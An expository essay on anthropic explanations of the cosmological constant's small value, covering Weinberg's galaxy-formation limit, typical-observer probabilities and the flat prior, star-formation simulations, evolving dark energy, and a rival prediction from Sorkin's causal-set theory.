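In general relativity, the cosmological constant, Λ, acts like an energy that belongs to space itself. Expansion dilutes matter but not this energy, because each new cubic metre of space contains the same amount of it. A positive constant eventually makes the expansion accelerate, and a negative one makes the universe collapse.

Quantum theory implies that empty space has energy, because fields fluctuate even where there are no particles. Weinberg (2000) explained in *The Cosmological Constant Problems* that the contributions to this energy that physicists can reliably calculate exceed what observations allow by about 120 powers of ten. Contributions that nobody can calculate might cancel them, but the cancellation would have to be accurate to 120 decimal places. Sorini, Peacock and Lombriser (2024), in *The impact of the cosmological constant on past and future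 star formation*, consider a common version of the calculation deeply flawed. Even in a better version, where each type of particle contributes an energy density about equal to the fourth power of its mass, the top quark alone would give a result more than 50 powers of ten too large.

According to *On likely values of the cosmological constant*, almost everyone believed until the late 1990s that the constant must be exactly zero. In 1998 two teams studying distant supernovae found that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. The energy of empty space makes up about 70 per cent of the total energy in the universe, and matter about 30 per cent. This created a new puzzle much like Dirac's. The density of matter falls by a factor of a thousand each time distances grow tenfold, so the two densities are similar for only a short part of cosmic history, which happens to include the present.

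### Weinberg's upper limit

In 1987 Weinberg asked how large the constant could be in a universe with observers. A large positive constant, like strongly negative curvature, keeps dense patches of matter expanding, so they never collapse into galaxies. To find the limit, consider a ball of matter soon after the first atoms formed, and choose units in which 8πG/3 is one:

1. Let the ball start with radius 1 and a density slightly above the average, ρ, by a fraction δ. When its radius is r, its speed of expansion v is given by v² = ρ/r + ρᵥr² − k, where ρᵥ is the energy density of empty space and k measures how tightly gravity binds the ball.
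2. The ball collapses only if v falls to zero. The first two terms have their smallest sum when r³ = ρ/(2ρᵥ), and the sum is then 3(ρ²ρᵥ/4)^(1/3). So k must be at least this large.
3. For a small excess of density that has grown since the big bang, k is 5ρδ/3.
4. Therefore galaxies form only if ρᵥ is less than about (500/729)ρδ³.

This is roughly the same as requiring that the energy of empty space be no denser than matter was when the earliest galaxies formed. Astronomers date galaxies by redshift, z, which measures how much the universe has stretched their light. Matter was (1 + z)³ times denser at redshift z than it is now. In 2000 Weinberg took the earliest known galaxies to be at redshift 5, which gives a limit of about 200 times the present density of matter. The measured value is about 90 times smaller than that limit.

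Astronomers have since widened the gap by finding earlier galaxies. The James Webb Space Telescope has found some at a redshift of 14, when matter was about 3,400 times denser than now. Galaxies that early raise the limit to about 1,500 times the measured constant. *Predicting the Cosmological Constant from the Causal Entropic Principle* had already estimated a gap of about three orders of magnitude and concluded that the observed value looks quite unlikely if galaxy formation is the only restriction.

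Weinberg also expected the constant not to be far below its limit. *Categorizing Different Approaches to the Cosmological Constant Problem* credits him with predicting in 1987 that astronomers would soon find a nonzero constant, since their observations were already within a few powers of ten of the limit. The early data were discouraging. Weinberg recalled that galaxy counts published in 1986 suggested a constant of about 10 per cent of the total energy and were consistent with zero. Physicists recognised that selection could not explain a constant that small. *Solutions to the cosmological constant problems* mentions another forecast, made before the supernova results, that the constant was probably comparable to a limit of about ten times the density of matter, or about 90 per cent of the total energy.

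### What a typical observer should measure

A universe at Weinberg's limit would have hardly any galaxies, so few observers would live in one. Martel, Shapiro and Weinberg (1998), in *Likely Values of the Cosmological Constant*, therefore calculated what a random astronomer should expect to find. They multiplied the probability of each value by the fraction of matter that ends up in galaxies:

P(ρᵥ) = F(ρᵥ) / ∫F(ρᵥ)dρᵥ.

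Here F is the fraction of matter in galaxies. No other probability appears because they assumed a flat prior, which treats all values as equally likely before selection. They reasoned that the range of values that allows galaxies is extremely narrow compared with the energies of particle physics, and that almost any smooth distribution is nearly constant over such a short interval unless it does something special at zero. They knew of nothing in fundamental physics that makes zero special. They remarked that temperatures in the Antarctic ice cannot go below absolute zero or above the melting point, but that we would not expect anything unusual at zero degrees Fahrenheit.

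The calculation applies to several types of ensemble, including Linde's domains. Hawking and the physicist Sidney Coleman had also described quantum theories in which the state vector of the universe combines terms with different constants, much as Carter had suggested to Icke for the strength of gravity.

To calculate F, Martel and colleagues treated each irregularity in the early universe as a dense ball inside a less dense shell, part of which later falls inward. They based the sizes of the irregularities on satellite measurements of the background radiation. They also had to decide how much matter must gather before observers can arise. If the mass required is between that of the bright part of a large galaxy and that of a small group of galaxies, our universe would be at the median with an energy density of empty space four to six times the density of matter. If the mass of a star cluster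 is enough, the ratio is about 12.

The measured ratio of 2.3 is therefore a little low. Weinberg later estimated the chance of a value as small as ours or smaller at 5 to 12 per cent, which he considered low but "not implausibly so".

Whether this was a prediction is debatable. When Martel and colleagues wrote, astronomers already had hints of a constant up to three times the density of matter, although an early supernova study pointed to a smaller one. Weinberg's 1987 forecast has a better claim to be a prediction, though it was much less precise. In 2004 Carter thought the case scientifically interesting as an explanation of our surroundings, but listed it among those that do not directly predict anything beyond well-established facts.

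Martel and colleagues wrote that their argument would not explain why the constant is small if it turned out to be more than a hundred times smaller than the average over all observers. *The Fine-Tuning of the Universe for Life* (2021) similarly argues that if astronomers had found a value ten orders of magnitude below the limit, physicists would have looked for a symmetry or a physical mechanism instead.

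### Doubts about the flat prior

*Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014) classes the argument among those that claim to get a prediction from a lack of knowledge. This fairly describes the flat prior, which is assumed because we know of no reason why values near zero should be more likely. A theory of how the constant varies could supply such a reason.

Garriga and Vilenkin gave an example in 1999 of how the prior might not be flat. Suppose that the energy of empty space depends on a field whose random starting values are all equally likely. Energies where the field's energy curve is shallow are then more likely, because more starting values lead to them. If the slope changes within the narrow range of energies that allows galaxies, the prior is not flat there. Weinberg replied that the prior remains flat for a large class of energy curves, so a flat prior is possible but not inevitable. In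 2025, Sandora still regarded the flat prior as fairly insensitive to the underlying physics.

String theory may not support the flat prior. *Counting AdS Vacua* (2025) counts the theory's solutions that have a negative constant and extends the result to positive ones. The number of solutions per unit of Λ then varies as Λ^(−b−1), where b depends on the type of solution. If b is positive, small constants are far more common than large ones. We should then expect a constant close to the smallest that the theory allows, and the limit from galaxies would have little effect on the prediction. The paper does not give the probability that each solution occurs, so it does not provide a definite alternative to the flat prior.

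### Counting observations instead of galaxies

Glenn Starkman and Roberto Trotta kept the flat prior but changed how much each universe counts. In *Why anthropic reasoning cannot predict Lambda* (2006), they weighted universes by the largest number of observations that their inhabitants could ever make:

1. In a universe with a positive constant, the temperature of space never falls below a minimum proportional to Λ^(1/2).
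2. Each observation uses at least an amount of energy proportional to the temperature. Observers can therefore make the most observations if they collect energy and save it until the universe is as cold as it will ever be.
3. If the constant is small, acceleration starts late and leaves more matter within reach. The energy that an observer can collect varies as Λ^(−1/2).
4. Dividing the energy by the cost of an observation, the number of possible observations varies as 1/Λ.

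With a flat prior, every power of ten then has the same weight, so the answer depends on how small the constant can be. Starkman and Trotta took the smallest value from the estimate of 10⁵⁰⁰ versions of string theory, which puts the minimum about 377 powers of ten below the value we observe. The chance of observing a constant at least as large as ours is about nine in a million. It rises to about five in ten thousand if intelligent observers arise when the universe is a tenth of its present age.

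The observed cosmological constant is slightly smaller than expected if we count galaxies and far larger than expected if we count possible observations. Choosing between these methods is an instance of the measure problem. Starkman and Trotta argued that their method, counting possible observations, was no worse than counting galaxies, though they did not claim it was better. They also argued that selection cannot explain the constant unless there is a reason to prefer one method.

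But most of the observations their method counts take place in the very distant future, when space has cooled to its minimum temperature. If we treat our own observation as typical, we should be surprised to be making it so early. The fraction of matter in galaxies seems a more natural guide to how many astronomers are in our position, though this does not prove that it is the right one.

### Letting the first irregularities vary

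Martel and colleagues also kept every other constant at its measured value. The most important of these is Q, the size of the irregularities in the early universe, which is about 10⁻⁵. The limit in Weinberg's argument is proportional to the cube of Q, so if Q were ten times larger, galaxies could form with a cosmological constant a thousand times greater.

Smolin reports calculations by Michael Graesser and colleagues in which the cosmological constant and Q both vary. The chance of a constant as small as ours falls from about 10 per cent to about one in ten thousand, depending on further assumptions. Smolin thinks it is hard to justify holding Q fixed, because in modern theories it depends on the details of inflation, which should differ between universes if anything does. He also cites the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who described universes with a cold big bang that would have galaxies,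 carbon chemistry and long-lived stars. If the ensemble contained such universes, we would have to count their observers too.

Martel and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. If other constants vary independently, they wrote, their result is the probability of each value of Λ in universes where the other constants are the same as ours. Graesser's result is consistent with that. Selection might explain why Λ is small given the size of the irregularities, but we would then need to explain separately why the irregularities are so small. This explanation is more limited than the one Carter hoped for, since his ensemble varied everything.

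### Simulated universes

Galaxy formation is more complicated than the collapse of a ball. Gas has to cool before it can form stars, and exploding stars and black holes heat it again. Several groups have therefore calculated how many stars form in universes with different constants. The figures below come from Sorini and colleagues, who compare their work with three earlier studies. They are based on a flat prior and the assumption that the number of observers is roughly proportional to the number of stars.

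| Study | Method | Median constant (ours = 1) | Chance of a constant no larger than ours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoh and colleagues (2017) | Model of galaxy formation, counting stars at 15 billion years | 9–12 | 7–10% |
| Barnes and colleagues (2018) | Simulation of gas, stars and black holes up to 20.7 billion years | 45–59 | 1.9–2.5% |
| Oh and colleagues (2022) | Simulation of gas and stars up to 97 billion years | 8 | 13% |
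| Sorini and colleagues (2024) | Equations for star formation over all future time | 539 | 0.5% |

Sorini and colleagues found that the share of ordinary matter that ever becomes stars peaks at about 27 per cent, when the cosmological constant is between a hundredth of its value in our universe and that value. If the constant is much smaller, clumps of matter keep merging into larger, thinner ones, where gas cools slowly. If it is much larger, few clumps form, though those that do still make stars efficiently.

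Our constant is therefore nearly ideal for making stars, but a typical observer would still measure a larger one. The share of matter that becomes stars falls below 5 per cent only when the constant is more than a hundred times ours. With a flat prior, values between one and a hundred times ours are 99 times as common as values between zero and ours. Even if only 5 per cent of their matter became stars, the universes with larger constants would together contain about 18 times as many stars as those with smaller ones.

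If this study is right, the average constant would be more than a hundred times ours, and the explanation given by Martel and colleagues fails by their own standard. It passes easily on Oh and Sudoh's figures but is at some risk of failing on Barnes's. The 2024 model does not explicitly include heating by black holes, which might reduce star formation in universes with large constants and so make ours less unusual. It also leaves out negative constants. Counting stars far into the future does not fully explain the difference, since stopping the count at 20.7 billion years raises the chance only to 0.7 per cent.

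Changing the prior or the measure has a much larger effect. If the prior gives equal weight to every value of the energy scale behind the constant, instead of every value of the constant itself, small values of the constant become more common and the chance rises from 0.5 to 39 per cent. Sorini and colleagues know of no good reason for this prior and warn against choosing a prior because it gives the desired answer. In the simulations by Barnes and colleagues, counting only observers in a region like the causal diamond raises the chance from about 2 per cent to between 73 and 93 per cent. Sorini and colleagues doubt that measure, because galaxies on opposite sides of the sky can both contain observers even if no signal can pass between them.

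The study also casts doubt on whether selection solves the second puzzle, why the energy density of empty space is similar to the density of matter now. The Sun formed almost exactly when the two were equal. In a universe with a hundred times our constant, half of all stars would form after about 20 billion years, when the energy of empty space would be some 10¹⁴ times denser than matter, so observers there would not find the two densities similar. Weinberg had hoped that selection would solve both puzzles, but it solves the second only if most observers measure a constant close to ours.

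### If dark energy changes

All these calculations assume that the energy of empty space stays constant. Since the first signs that dark energy is weakening, the evidence has become stronger but not conclusive:

- *DESI results* (2025) describes the evidence that the DESI survey reported in March 2025 as significantly stronger than its earlier evidence, while *DESI Dark Secrets* (2025) points out that a true constant still fits the data well.
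- Space Daily's *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026) notes that the signal comes from combining several sets of data, and that another result in 2026 moved part of the evidence back towards a constant.
- In September 2026 a catalogue of almost 3,000 supernovae gave further evidence of change, as Lea (2026) reports in *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving*.
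- In November, according to Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026), a 20-year galaxy survey published final results that do not quite fit the standard theory. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, quotes the astrophysicist Catherine Heymans as "very convinced" that the universe may be expanding differently than expected.

A slow change in dark energy would leave Weinberg's limit nearly intact, because the limit depends on how dense dark energy is while galaxies form. The original puzzle would also remain. If dark energy comes from a field that is slowly losing energy, physicists still have to explain why the energy of empty space does not add an enormous constant amount. Weinberg raised this objection in 2000 to theories of changing dark energy, which he thought solved neither puzzle.

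However, the probabilities would be harder to calculate, because physicists would need a prior for each property of the field instead of a flat prior for a single number. Murai and Takahashi (2025) try this in *Why w ≠ -1?*. Here w is the pressure of dark energy divided by its energy density, which is exactly −1 for a true constant. In their model the constant is negative, as string theory seems to favour, and the energy of a very light field called an axion outweighs it. The axion starts near the top of an energy hill and slowly rolls down, so dark energy fades and the universe eventually collapses.

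If the axion is too heavy, it rolls down too soon unless it starts almost exactly at the top. If it is too light, it has too little energy to outweigh the negative constant. For masses in between, Murai and Takahashi find that w typically differs from −1 by about 0.1, in line with the hints from DESI.

This is not purely a selection effect, because Murai and Takahashi require observers to see the expansion accelerating, as we do, but observers do not need acceleration to exist. Without that requirement, their argument no longer rules out very light axions. The main version of their model also spreads the density of dark energy over values up to 2,306 times ours, so it does not explain why ours is so low. Murai and Takahashi call this an upper limit, but 16 per cent of observers in the study by Sorini and colleagues measure a higher value. A version in which the axion has a narrower energy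 hill does favour densities close to ours.

The similar densities of matter and dark energy today may be easier to explain if the universe eventually ends. *Falsifiable anthropic model from the string landscape* (2026) uses the same type of model and considers only whether intelligent life can exist in a universe, not how many observers it has. Typical universes in the model remain suitable for life for a few tens of billions of years before they collapse, so no observers live in a distant future when matter has become negligible. But Murai and Takahashi point out that it is unclear whether universes that collapse should count as much as those that last forever.

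### How strongly the agreement supports an ensemble

Smolin separates Weinberg's upper limit from Weinberg's claim about typical observers. He criticizes the limit on the same grounds as Hoyle's prediction about carbon. He argues that the limit follows from the existence of galaxies, and that a robot or a disembodied spirit could derive it as easily as we can.

He is right about the limit. But the existence of galaxies is compatible with any smaller positive value, and with zero, so it gives no reason to expect a constant within a few powers of ten of the limit. The ensemble does give such a reason if the prior is flat and we are typical observers. Smolin replies that this second argument is unreliable because the predicted value changes so much when Q varies.

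As a rough comparison, suppose that someone who rejects the ensemble gives equal weight to each of the hundred powers of ten below Weinberg's limit. The chance that the constant lies between a tenth of our value and our value is then 1 per cent. If the ensemble exists, a flat prior and the simulations of Oh and colleagues put the chance at about 12 per cent, so the measurement favours the ensemble by about 12 to 1. With the figures of Sorini and colleagues, the chance is about half a per cent, and the measurement counts against the ensemble by about 2 to 1. The choice of a hundred powers of ten is arbitrary, but the example shows that the case for the ensemble depends on details of star formation that astronomers have not settled. With either set of figures, the measurement refutes the view that the constant is zero.

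Ellis thinks the agreement makes an ensemble more plausible but does not establish that one exists. Something else might have produced a value in the range that an ensemble predicts. The prediction is also only probabilistic and assumes that we are typical. Ellis concludes that no value of the constant could prove or disprove the existence of other universes. That is true, but an improbable enough value could still give us good reason to reject a particular ensemble with a definite measure, as Sorini and colleagues argue.

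There is already a rival of the kind Ellis describes. *O Nature, Where Art Thou?* (2026) recounts that the physicist Rafael Sorkin predicted a constant of about the right size in the late 1980s and early 1990s, without an ensemble. Sorkin supposed that space-time consists of a finite number of indivisible events. A random count of events typically varies by about its square root, and in his theory this makes Λ fluctuate by about one over the square root of the volume of space-time. In Planck units the universe is about 8 × 10⁶⁰ old, so that volume is roughly the fourth power of this number, and Λ should be about 10⁻¹²². The measured value is about 3 × 10⁻¹²². Sorkin also predicted that the constant would change over time, so good evidence of change might favour his theory over an ensemble of true constants. But his argument is rough, and the theory of quantum gravity behind it is incomplete.

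Even if selection explains the cosmological constant, the explanation may not extend to the constants that interested Carter. Weinberg pointed out that a field which lets the energy of empty space vary smoothly need not interact with ordinary particles. A similar field that set the masses or charges of particles would have to interact with them, so collisions would produce very light new particles that physicists should probably have seen by now. This objection does not apply if a constant can take only separate values, as in the string landscape, but an ensemble of that kind needs its own evidence.
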